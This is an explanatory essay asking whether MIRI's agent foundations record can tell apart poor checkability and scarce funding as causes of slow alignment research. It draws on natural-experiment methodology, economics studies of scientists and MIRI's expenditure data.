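# What MIRI's Record Can and Cannot Show About the Speed of Hard-to-Check Research

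## Why is MIRI's record used as evidence about research speed?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its existence it has worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Among researchers, MIRI is best known for its work on agent foundations, the attempt to describe mathematically how an agent should reason and choose, including when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person or a program.

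MIRI made this research its main focus in 2013 and published an agenda for it in 2014. In 2017 it started a second programme that involved much more engineering, and in 2024 the agent foundations team left. Over those eleven years, a handful of people worked on abstract problems without reaching the general theory they wanted. People now use their record as evidence in a debate about research speed, meaning progress towards a stated goal per year or per researcher. The debate is about why alignment research lags behind research that makes AI systems more capable, and whether it will still lag once AI systems do much of the work in both.

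### What agent foundations set out to do

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave the reasons for the programme in their MIRI agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. A system smarter than its designers may find plans that its designers did not test for, so good behaviour in testing is not enough to justify trust. Designers also need to state precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve and explain why that system solves it. The explanation has to wait until such systems exist, but stating the problem is theoretical work that people could begin at once.

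Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards through it. No computer can build the whole tree, but the description gave programmers the concepts to judge practical shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for intelligence in general.

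One part of the agenda is decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets more by defecting: 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0. But if a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two must make the same choice, even though neither can influence the other. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each or 1 each, so cooperating is better. Under standard causal reasoning, which varies one player's move while holding the other's fixed, defecting still comes out ahead. Fixing this requires a rule for what else would be different if the program's output were different, when in fact the program can produce only one output. Soares and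 Fallenstein had no such rule, but they did have awkward cases that any candidate would need to handle, such as an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

A second example concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth already follows from what one knows but would take too long to work out. Suppose a box has one chute going in, two chutes coming out, and a complicated mechanism inside that sends a ball to one exit or the other. Someone who does not know which mechanism is in the box may be unsure where the ball will come out, and ordinary probability theory can represent that uncertainty. But someone who has the full blueprint may still be unsure, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this second kind of uncertainty,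 because if the blueprint B logically implies that the ball leaves by the left chute L, then P(L | B) = 1, however long the derivation.

A better theory would tell a reasoner with limited time how confident to be in statements it cannot yet prove or refute. By 2014, researchers had proposed several starting distributions. Hutter and colleagues had defined one with desirable properties, but Sawin and Demski later proved that no computation can approximate it. According to the agenda, part of the problem was that nobody knew which properties to ask for or which ones were possible.

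The agenda also covers agents that reason about their own successors. Suppose an AI system is about to build a more intelligent one and must judge whether the new system will behave. It cannot predict what the successor would do in every situation, since a successor it could predict so completely would not be any smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. The natural argument, that the successor reasons as its builder does and the builder's reasoning is sound, fails in formal logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on such a system cannot use it to certify another agent that relies on the same one. Soares and Fallenstein could point only to partial solutions in toy models.

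Work on problems like these does produce results. Soares and Fallenstein cite a model by Bárász and colleagues, with working code, in which programs read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about their opponent. Some of these programs cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without being open to exploitation. A competent logician can check the proof, but it is much harder to check whether the result brings anyone closer to a safe AI system, and no experiment in 2014 could have shown that.

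A decade later, the *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the programme at MIRI. The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organisation. MIRI explained that as AI capabilities advanced, the two had grown steadily more pessimistic about this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

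### Why the cause of slow progress matters

If alignment research moves slowly, one popular explanation is that its results are hard to check, meaning that other people can't easily and reliably tell whether a piece of research is correct and serves its purpose. The other is that too few people and too little money have gone into it.

If alignment has only been short of researchers, AI systems that can do research will fill the gap, and alignment should speed up roughly as much as capabilities research does. If the difficulty is telling good work from bad, adding AI researchers will help much less.

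As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that AI systems make every part of research ten times faster except judging results, which stays at human speed. If judging takes a share s of the original time, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/10). A field that spends 5% of its time on judging becomes about 6.9 times faster, while one that spends half its time on judging becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Real research is messier, and AI systems may help with judging too, but the people in this dispute worry about a gap of that size between alignment and capabilities.

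In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the worry using two feedback loops. In the first, capable AI systems help build more capable ones. In the second, people use capable AI systems to make the next ones safe. He expects a disaster if the first loop accelerates rapidly while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, unless little safety work is needed or developers hold back.

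A note written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, makes the same comparison. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* asks whether AI systems can automate alignment research as fast as capabilities research. It qualifies "as fast as" because progress in the two fields has no common unit. What matters is whether people solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach that level.

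### The case that poor checkability is to blame

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" domains, there is a crisp metric, such as a model's error in predicting text, and researchers judge a new idea mainly by whether it improves the metric. In "normal science", which includes biology and physics, they have to ask fuzzier questions, such as whether the experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits the other data. Experts still reach agreement fairly often, which Carlsmith credits to repeated contact with experiments and to formal methods like those mathematicians use to check proofs. Agreement is harder to reach in fields with less of either. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, for example, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

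The remaining category is "conceptual research", where people evaluate claims mainly by thinking and arguing about them. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because people could check its predictions and mathematics. Carlsmith observes that disagreement in conceptual domains is widespread and persistent, and that people's record of telling good work from bad looks weak.

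He classes experimental work, which makes up a good deal of alignment research, as normal science. He classes efforts to improve the theoretical understanding of agency as conceptual research, and one of his examples is MIRI's 2016 attempt, by Garrabrant and colleagues, to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty. This may look odd, since he counts mathematics and logic as normal science. He probably means that nobody doubts the proofs, but people can only judge whether the definitions capture what matters for a real AI system by thinking about it.

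Carlsmith thinks the obstacle can be reduced. He finds current AI systems decent at philosophy, and he notes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what good work looks like even when they disagree about the answers. He also expects it to help if people first automate experimental alignment research, whose output they can evaluate, and then use a great deal of that research to test ways of supervising the conceptual part.

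*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) makes a more pessimistic version of the argument. It places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack them, and reasonable experts may disagree about the results. The trouble comes from what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Fuzziness alone is not a great problem. For example, it is hard to write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but anybody can see whether an answer is right.

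They expect such tasks to be more common in alignment than in capabilities research. A developer who wants a more capable model can train it, run it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The equivalent test for alignment would be to deploy a dangerous system and see whether it does harm. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal. They must also combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same hidden mistake. Ten papers that rest on one false assumption are worth much less than ten independent papers. Bowkis and colleagues add another such task, steering a whole body of research, which includes deciding which directions deserve effort. Steering research was a large part of MIRI's work.

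*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes the asymmetry as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Somebody who wants an AI system to make money can score it on a simulated trading account, then on a real one, then on the value of a company that it runs. Each step is riskier and more informative than the last, and even the riskiest gives some feedback that a company could survive. Alignment may have no such gradual series of tests. One reader who commented on the LessWrong posting of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* concluded that capabilities research might be easier to automate as a matter of logic, whatever effort people put into alignment.

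These arguments are about whether anyone can recognise good research, and above all whether people can trust research done by machines. Bowkis and colleagues mainly fear false confidence, a safety assessment that looks convincing and is wrong. Slowness is a different harm, but their historical examples suggest how hard-to-check research could lead to it. Individual scientists have often judged badly, and nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a "luminiferous aether" that was supposed to carry light waves. Physics progressed anyway because later experiments exposed the mistakes. That correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. A field with weak correction can spend years on a dead end without finding out, which from outside would look like slow progress. This mechanism is plausible, and MIRI's record is used as evidence for it because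 it seems to offer a real case of slow, hard-to-check research.

### The case that a lack of people and money is to blame

From the start, MIRI's own pitch included the shortage of people working on alignment. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that significant effort was going into making AI systems more capable and "comparatively little" into aligning superintelligent ones. The title of a later essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, is blunter. Its author did not admire MIRI and professed deep scepticism about abstract work on decision theory. Someone can agree that alignment needs far more people and still doubt that they should work on MIRI's programme.

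Research that is easier to check can also run short of resources. In 2023 OpenAI launched its Superalignment team, which aimed to solve alignment in four years. Much of its work was experimental. The company disbanded the team in 2024 after both of the team's leaders left. MIRI reported that one of them, Jan Leike, had complained that the team struggled to get the computing power it needed. An inability to evaluate results was therefore not the only thing that held the team back.

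Carlsmith emphasizes evaluation but also treats shortages as a serious danger. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work for AI systems to learn from. Even after AI systems can do the research well, a developer might give it too little time, staff, money or computing power. The two explanations can therefore both be true, and a person who accepts both still has to decide how much weight to give each.

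*How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that clear evidence of a problem on the scale of the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in current money, would be a strong reason for dramatically more funding. This argument depends on more funding producing more progress. If progress is limited by the difficulty of checking research, much of a large new budget would pay for work that nobody can assess, and funders might do better to spend on ways of assessing it.

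### The inference from MIRI's record

Both sides can make use of MIRI. The reasoning is seldom spelled out, but it comes to something like this:

1. Agent foundations was hard to check and poorly funded.
2. Able people worked on it for about a decade.
3. It moved slowly.
4. Therefore either (a) low checkability slows research, or (b) low funding slows research.

In this reconstruction of the argument, people who favour the checkability explanation conclude 4a, and those who favour the resource explanation conclude 4b. Carlsmith comes closest to 4a. He classes MIRI's work on logical uncertainty as conceptual and holds that people evaluate conceptual research poorly, but he bases that verdict on fields such as philosophy and politics, not on MIRI's speed. Bowkis and colleagues describe the mechanism for 4a, using examples from physics and psychology. The nearest claims to 4b are Soares and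 Fallenstein's remark about comparatively little effort and the complaint in the title of *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. Neither is an inference from MIRI's results, and the remark dates from 2014, before most of the record existed.

Researchers in agent foundations have argued about the record more directly. Some think MIRI's slow progress should make others less hopeful about similar work. Others answer that MIRI was mostly aiming at something other than a general theory of agency, so its pace is weak evidence that such a theory is hard to find. They are debating difficulty, a possible cause of slow progress that is distinct from checkability and funding and that the four lines above leave out.

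Premise 3 also needs qualifying, because the judgement MIRI reported in 2024 was about getting results within the relevant timeframes, while AI capabilities were advancing quickly. A mathematical programme could progress at an ordinary pace for mathematics and still be far too late for its purpose. Calling the programme slow in the sense that 4a and 4b require means specifying what it was slower than.

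A more basic problem is that 4a and 4b rest on the same single record. Both arguments share premises 1 to 3, so those premises cannot favour one conclusion over the other. The work stayed hard to check throughout, and only a few people ever did it, but its funding became stable. "Poorly funded" in premise 1 therefore fits the early years better than the later ones, and the reason MIRI gave for parting with the team in 2024 was pessimism about the work, not a lack of money. The better funding does not show which explanation is right either, because the researchers and the problems they concentrated on changed over the same years. Low checkability may also contribute to low funding, in addition to any direct harm it does, because funders who cannot tell whether research is succeeding have a reason to give it less.

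Because of how MIRI chose its problems, the ones that were hard to check also had few people working on them. Soares and Fallenstein limited their agenda to topics that were, among other things, "uncrowded", meaning that few people were working on them and that ordinary AI research might never solve them. They left out program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software does what it should. They thought it absolutely crucial, but left it out mainly because a lively community was already studying it. Program verification is about as checkable as research gets. They included logical uncertainty, which had few researchers and no agreed idea of what a good answer would look like.

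## What would a real natural experiment on research speed need?

To find out whether a shortage of money held MIRI back, one would have to rerun 2013 to 2024 with the same people, the same problems and a much larger budget. Testing whether poor checkability held it back would take a different rerun, in which the budget stayed the same but outsiders had an easy, reliable way to judge the results. Each rerun is a counterfactual, a version of events in which one cause is different and the other conditions are the same. The effect of that cause is the difference between the actual outcome and the counterfactual one. Nobody can observe the counterfactual outcome, so investigators have to estimate it from other cases.

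Experimenters do this by random assignment. Suppose a funder has 100 research groups and draws lots to decide which 50 get double their usual budget. Some groups are more talented than others and some work on harder problems, but the draw spreads these differences roughly evenly over both halves. The 50 groups without extra money then show about how fast the other 50 would have moved without it. The funder doesn't need to know which groups are talented or which problems are hard, but does need many groups. With only one in each half, even a fair draw would reveal very little, because the two groups might differ in many other ways.

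Funders seldom want to award large grants by lottery, so people who study research speed look for cases where something similar happened by accident.

### Experiments that nobody planned

In a natural experiment, a cause varies almost as if by chance, without the investigator arranging it. During the Vietnam War, for example, the United States drew birth dates to decide which young men to draft. A man's birthday has little to do with his talent or ambition, so economists could later compare men with high and low draft numbers to estimate how military service affects earnings.

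In *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences*, the political scientist Dunning (2012) classes natural experiments as observational studies, because the random or nearly random assignment comes from social and political processes rather than from the researcher. In the chapter *Standard Natural Experiments*, he remarks that researchers discover natural experiments more than they design them. They then have to persuade readers that the assignment was as good as random. This takes little argument for a lottery, but for most other events they need evidence that the affected and unaffected cases looked alike beforehand, and that nobody could foresee the event and prepare for it.

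Dunning judges a natural experiment by the plausibility of its as-if random assignment, the credibility of its statistical model and the relevance of its intervention. The model matters more when assignment is doubtful, because the analyst then has to correct for differences between the groups, and each correction rests on an assumption. A study can meet the first two criteria and still lack relevance. If a study showed that winning $10,000 in a lottery makes mathematicians no more productive, a funder would still know little about the effect of a ten-year research budget.

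For a claim about what slows research down, these ideas lead to six requirements:

- a definite counterfactual, so that "slow" means slower than something in particular
- a comparison group that can stand in for the counterfactual
- assignment that is as good as random, so that the groups do not already differ in talent or in the difficulty of their problems
- several units, whether researchers, teams or fields, so that one lucky or unlucky case cannot decide the result
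- an outcome that investigators measure in the same way for every unit and throughout the period
- where people dispute which of two causes was at work, cases in which the two vary separately

### The weakest design

Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), a guide to research on teaching, became a standard catalogue of the ways a causal claim can go wrong. It examines 16 designs against 12 threats to valid inference. The first design is the "one-shot case study", in which an investigator observes a single group once, after it has undergone some treatment. Campbell and Stanley judged that this design has "almost no scientific value" and included it only as a minimum reference point.

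Campbell and Stanley object that evidence requires at least one comparison, and the one-shot design leaves its comparison implicit. Investigators study one case closely and compare it with a general expectation of what would have happened otherwise, based on other events they casually noticed and remember. More detail about the one case doesn't improve that expectation. Campbell and Stanley call the laborious collection of such detail "misplaced precision". They would rather investigators make half as many observations and use the effort they save to study a comparison case. They even thought it close to unethical for education departments to accept one-shot studies as dissertations.

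The inference from MIRI's record has this form, with X as about a decade of poor funding or poor checkability, O as slow progress, and whatever pace the reader expected as the comparison. Someone who watched deep learning over the same years will expect faster progress than someone who remembers that mathematicians worked with probability for almost three centuries before Kolmogorov gave it its modern axioms in 1933. Reading every MIRI paper would not settle which expectation is reasonable.

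MIRI's funding became more stable over the years, so it seems possible to compare the organisation with its earlier self. Campbell and Stanley write this design as O₁ X O₂ (observe, treat, observe again). They consider it worth using where nothing better is possible, but present it as a bad example because many things other than the treatment can produce a difference between the two observations.

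Campbell and Stanley call one of these rival explanations history, meaning other events that happen between the observations. In 1940, Collier studied how reading Nazi propaganda affected students' attitudes. France fell while the students were reading, and Campbell and Stanley think the news probably changed their attitudes more than the propaganda did. History becomes a more serious rival explanation as the gap between observations grows. MIRI's gap was several years long, and machine learning changed enormously during it.

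Another problem is maturation, or change that comes with time. Researchers gain experience, which should speed them up, but they may also solve the easier problems first and be left with the harder ones. The measuring instrument can also change. Teachers who grade essays at the start and end of a year may become stricter or more lenient, so Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the two batches together and grading them without knowing which batch each essay came from. Somebody could try this with MIRI's papers, but only the published ones, and in 2018 MIRI announced that it would not publish new results unless it had a specific reason to.

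Choosing MIRI as the example may distort the comparison. Campbell and Stanley illustrate the problem with invented test scores that average 10 and have a correlation of 0.5 between the first and second tests. Students who scored 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second, even though nothing has happened to improve their performance. A very low score usually includes some bad luck, which tends not to repeat. If people discuss MIRI's record because it was disappointing, it probably includes some bad luck too. Attributing the whole shortfall to funding or checkability would then overstate the effect of either one.

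People can learn about causes from single cases, as an accident investigator does on finding a cracked bolt, and Dunning gives qualitative evidence a central role in his own approach. In MIRI's case, similar evidence might be a memo showing that a promising line of work stopped because the money ran out, or a mistake that the team built on for years and that a simple test would have exposed. Such evidence could explain a particular delay. It would help much less in judging how much of the overall slowness came from delays of that kind, which is what the two general explanations disagree about.

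### Three studies of scientists

Economists have compared many scientists whose circumstances changed in different ways. Three of their studies come much closer to the standard than MIRI's record does, though none fully meets it.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life-science research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its investigators a lot of freedom. Scientists who depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder, face shorter review cycles, promise specific results in advance and risk losing their grants if a project fails. The comparison group was NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI investigators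 before appointment, then compared how each group's output changed.

They estimated that an HHMI appointment led a scientist to publish 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The design has several units, a comparison group and one measure of output for everyone. Its weak point is how scientists are assigned, because HHMI picks people it expects to do well. Weighting can correct for differences in past publications, but not for promise that HHMI's reviewers noticed and a publication list doesn't show. For a similar reason, Campbell and Stanley thought that the related practice of matching misled investigators more often than it helped them.

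HHMI's support also combines generous money, a longer horizon, freedom to change direction and a prestigious title, so the study estimates only their combined effect. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to the question of how evaluation affects the pace of research, but the difference is in how the funders evaluate scientists. HHMI judges its investigators later and more forgivingly than NIH does. Results from HHMI laboratories are no easier or harder for biologists to check than results from NIH-funded ones.

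The collapse of the Soviet Union gave economists a case in which assignment was far more plausibly random. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied what happened when Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States after 1992. For decades the Soviet authorities had restricted travel, opened letters and controlled publication abroad, and mathematics in the two countries had developed in different directions. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Experts on both sides expected the Soviet system to last, so American mathematicians had not chosen their fields in the 1970s and 1980s in anticipation of competing or collaborating with Soviet newcomers.

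Of the 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, 336 went to the United States, and they were among the most productive. Borjas and Doran used publication records for 29,392 American mathematicians to calculate how closely each one's earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities. Americans in fields with little Soviet work formed the comparison group. Borjas and Doran then measured how each mathematician's output changed after 1992, allowing for career stage and for changes that affected everyone in a given year.

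A mathematician whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly lost about 0.13 papers a year relative to one whose fields were uncorrelated with it. Over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008, this comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American mathematician published in that time. This estimate compares correlations of one and zero, and few real mathematicians are that far apart. Among the ten most prolific American mathematicians, for instance, the correlation ran from roughly zero to 0.63.

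A rival explanation is that the fields popular in the Soviet Union were already going out of fashion. To test this, Borjas and Doran allowed each of 63 fields to rise and fall on its own from year to year, and the effect remained about the same size after they adjusted for the change of scale. They also compared the ten countries with the largest mathematical communities. Losses tended to be greater where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians published more in international journals.

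The remaining weakness is that a count of papers doesn't show why a mathematician published less. She may have proved less, or someone else may have taken the job or the journal pages she would have had. When people stopped publishing altogether, Borjas and Doran could not tell which had happened. Total mathematical output in the United States barely changed, because the émigrés' papers roughly made up for the ones Americans didn't write.

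The émigrés in the study entered a crowded profession where jobs and money stayed scarce. Arthur Jaffe, then chair of mathematics at Harvard, and the university's president asked 54 foundations to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused. Adding both people and jobs to agent foundations, which had only a handful of workers, would have been quite different. The study is therefore weak evidence against the idea that more people would have sped up that field.

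Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the First World War to study a different resource, access to the best existing research. Scientists who cite leading work tend to write better papers, but this correlation is weak evidence that access helps. As the three researchers explain in a column for the economics website VoxEU, highly productive scientists may simply belong to networks whose members cite each other. The war disrupted access for reasons unrelated to scientists' productivity. From 1914 it split the scientific world into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Journals arrived late or not at all, international conferences stopped or admitted only one side, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies.

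Iaria and colleagues collected lists of university scientists from around the world and papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of work from home. Ignorance of the new research explains this better than spite, because citations to the enemy's pre-war work showed no such disproportionate fall. Scientists who read the enemy's new papers but refused to cite them should have stopped citing the older ones too.

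The war reduced some scientists' access to research much more than others'. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading foreign research, while American biologists had relied more on domestic research. The biochemists' yearly output of papers is estimated to have fallen by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Access to the best work seems to have mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research had declines at least twice as large as those who had relied on the top 3%.

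War disrupts research in many other ways, and Iaria and colleagues tried to rule them out. They controlled for yearly shocks to each field within each camp, such as the effect of war work on Allied chemistry. They checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who depended on foreign research did not die at a higher rate. Leaving out chemists, who did the most weapons work, made no real difference. A shock that hit one field in one country could still bias the results, for example if American biochemists took on more war duties than biochemists in other Allied countries. That objection is much narrower than the objections to the inference from MIRI.

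In all three studies, the investigators could apply one measure of output to everyone. Papers and citations are crude measures, and the number of papers might have little to do with progress towards a theory of agency. But a crude measure distorts a comparison less when it errs in the same way for both groups. Iaria and colleagues also looked for signs of important work, such as research worthy of a Nobel Prize nomination and the first use of new scientific words like "isotope" and "superconductor". The scientists whom the war had cut off from foreign research fell behind on these measures too.

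None of the three events changed how easily people could tell good research from bad. A natural experiment on research speed would need something that made work easier to check in some fields without changing their funding. If a proof assistant (a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof) became practical for algebra ten years before geometry for purely technical reasons, one could test whether algebra sped up relative to geometry over those ten years. Even a clear result would only partly apply to agent foundations, where checking the proofs was never the main difficulty, so Dunning's question about the relevance of the intervention would come up again.

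### Why one record cannot separate the causes

MIRI's slow progress has at least four candidate causes, namely funding, checkability, the difficulty of the problems and the quality of the team. If v is research speed, one can write

v = g(F, C, D, Q)

where F is funding, C checkability, D difficulty and Q team quality. The people who argue about MIRI want to know about the function g, in particular how much v would change if only F or only C changed. MIRI's record supplies, at best, one value of v for one combination of the four.

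A simple version of g makes the problem easy to see. Let v₀ be the speed of an ordinary programme, one with adequate funding, checkable results, problems of average difficulty and a typical team. Suppose that each of MIRI's circumstances divides that speed by some factor, and count the factors in halvings:

log₂(v₀ / v) = f + c + d + q

Here f is the number of times that poor funding halves the speed, c the number of times that poor checkability does, and d the number for difficult problems. The last term, q, is negative if the team was better than typical, because a good team speeds the work up. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that somebody proved that MIRI moved at exactly one eighth of the ordinary pace. Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, the four numbers must add up to 3. All of these combinations do:

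| Explanation | f (funding) | c (checkability) | d (difficulty) | q (team) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only money mattered | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only checkability mattered | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The problems were simply hard | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Three causes mattered equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An excellent team faced hard, underfunded work | 2 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

There are infinitely many other explanations. In the last row, a team four times as fast as a typical one still works at an eighth of the ordinary pace, for reasons unrelated to checkability. One equation with four unknowns isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. In practice there are even more unknowns, because nobody knows v₀ and the equation should also include luck.

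More cases would help only if funding and checkability did not always vary together. Suppose investigators studied 1,000 research programmes with equally difficult problems and equally good teams, where half were well funded and easy to check and the other half were poorly funded and hard to check. If they measured speed perfectly and found that the first half moved at 8 units a year and the second at 2, they would know that the differences in funding and checkability together account for two halvings of speed (f + c = 2), but not whether funding accounts for both, checkability for both, or each for one. Adding another million programmes of the same two kinds would not reduce that uncertainty.

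The explanations come apart only in programmes that have one disadvantage without the other:

| Type of programme | If only funding matters | If only checkability matters | If both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well funded, easy to check | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Well funded, hard to check | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Poorly funded, easy to check | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Poorly funded, hard to check | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first and last rows are the same under every explanation, and MIRI belonged in the last row in its early years, partly because it had sought out uncrowded problems. Its later, better-funded years don't supply a case for the second row, because the people and problems were different, so d and q changed along with F.

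The two effects also may not simply add up. Perhaps money speeds up research only when people can tell which projects deserve it. A poorly funded programme with checkable results might then move at 4 units a year and a well-funded one at 8, while programmes with uncheckable results move at 2 whatever their budget. This pattern also fits the first and last rows, but it implies that a larger grant to a programme like MIRI's would not speed it up. If only funding matters, the same grant would make the programme four times as fast.

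Scored against the six requirements, MIRI's case looks like this:

| Requirement | MIRI's case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A definite counterfactual | Easy to put into words, for example the same people and problems with more money, but claims that MIRI was slow seldom specify one | Partly met |
| A comparison group | Readers supply their own from memory; academic decision theory and formal epistemology are possible stand-ins | Not met |
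| Assignment as good as random | MIRI deliberately chose uncrowded problems, and some of these were also hard to check | Not met |
| Several units | One organisation with a handful of researchers | Not met |
| The same outcome measure throughout | No agreed measure of progress, and no publication by default from 2018 | Not met |
| Causes that vary separately | Funding improved while checkability stayed low, but the people and problems changed over the same years | Barely met |

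## How much can the record of one small organisation show?

Borjas and Doran studied so many mathematicians that a few brilliant or unlucky careers could not decide their result. The record of agent foundations at MIRI comes from far fewer people. Scott Garrabrant, a leading member of the team from 2017 until it left MIRI, put the average over a decade at about four, counting only researchers whose work was public enough for outsiders to notice a lack of progress. That makes about 40 researcher-years, roughly as many as a large mathematics department completes in one year.

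### What MIRI spent and whom it employed

MIRI as a whole was bigger than this team, and much bigger after 2017. American nonprofits report their finances to the tax authority, and the news organisation ProPublica keeps a database of these reports. Its page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists MIRI's expenses for every year since 2010. The table starts in 2013.

| Year | Expenses ($ million) | Staff and work |
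|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.70 | Technical research becomes the main focus |
| 2014 | 0.95 | |
| 2015 | 1.65 | |
| 2016 | 1.76 | MIRI adds a second agenda, on machine learning |
| 2017 | 2.12 | An engineering-heavy programme starts, with a plan for ten more research staff |
| 2018 | 3.66 | Three research hires since the plan |
| 2019 | 6.05 | Eight research hires since the plan |
| 2020 | 7.72 | Research team of about 20 |
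| 2021 | 6.81 | |
| 2022 | 5.33 | 32 employees in all |
| 2023 | 6.88 | |
| 2024 | 6.51 | The agent foundations team leaves at the end of June |

These totals roughly match what MIRI and its funders reported at the time. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, put MIRI's expenses for 2015 at $1.65 million and its budget for 2016 at about $2 million. MIRI (2020) expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, a little less than the figure on its tax return. MIRI also housed a separate research group, AI Impacts, which had earmarked funding and may account for part of the difference.

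MIRI spent about $50 million over the twelve years, 86% of it after 2017. Very little of that growth went to agent foundations. MIRI's yearly updates don't break down research staff by team, so the size of the agent foundations team in any one year is uncertain. But MIRI (2019) expected a research team of 20 by February 2020, and Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, another compilation of tax data, lists 32 employees for 2022. If the public agent foundations team was near its average of four in those years, it made up about a fifth of the researchers in 2020 and an eighth of the employees in 2022.

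### Why the larger budget is no test of funding

MIRI's spending rose elevenfold between 2013 and 2020, but agent foundations research did not speed up nearly as much. This is weak evidence against the funding explanation, because most of the extra money paid for other things.

MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, for the new research directions it had begun that year. MIRI's *October 2019 Newsletter* (2019) explained that these directions gained more from a larger team and needed skills that were "a lot easier to hire for". MIRI (2018) was also hiring for agent foundations, "though at a much slower pace". By 2020 the new directions had been MIRI's largest focus for several years.

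Each researcher also cost more. When donors gave more than expected in 2017, MIRI spent the surplus on recruiting workshops, a larger summer internship programme, better offices and competitive salaries for senior hires. It also raised the pay of existing staff who had asked for low salaries to keep costs down. One senior hire, Edward Kmett, was a well-known programmer who worked on making programming languages more reliable. MIRI paid him $428,513 in 2019, nearly as much as it had paid all its staff together in 2014. In 2020, moving people out of Berkeley during the pandemic raised spending further. This spending may have been worthwhile, but a dollar spent in 2020 bought much less agent foundations research than one spent in 2014.

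Output became harder to count as well. MIRI stopped publishing by default in 2018, and two years later it warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Outsiders therefore saw the least of MIRI's work in the years when it had the most to spend. A before-and-after comparison tends to understate the effect of money, because spending grew far more than the effort on agent foundations did, and some of what that effort produced may have stayed private.

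Another confound is that success can attract money as well as result from it, because funders give more to researchers who seem to be succeeding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. After commissioning reviews of MIRI's recent work, it concluded that progress had been limited and that the agenda was less promising than others it might support, and it gave $500,000 instead.

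Open Philanthropy changed course sooner than it had planned. Its next grant was $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for reasoning under logical uncertainty. MIRI had produced this result, its most admired, on less than $2 million a year, and the result helped to bring in the money. Because the result came so close to the start of MIRI's fastest growth, someone who plotted its budget against its achievements might wrongly credit the extra money for it.

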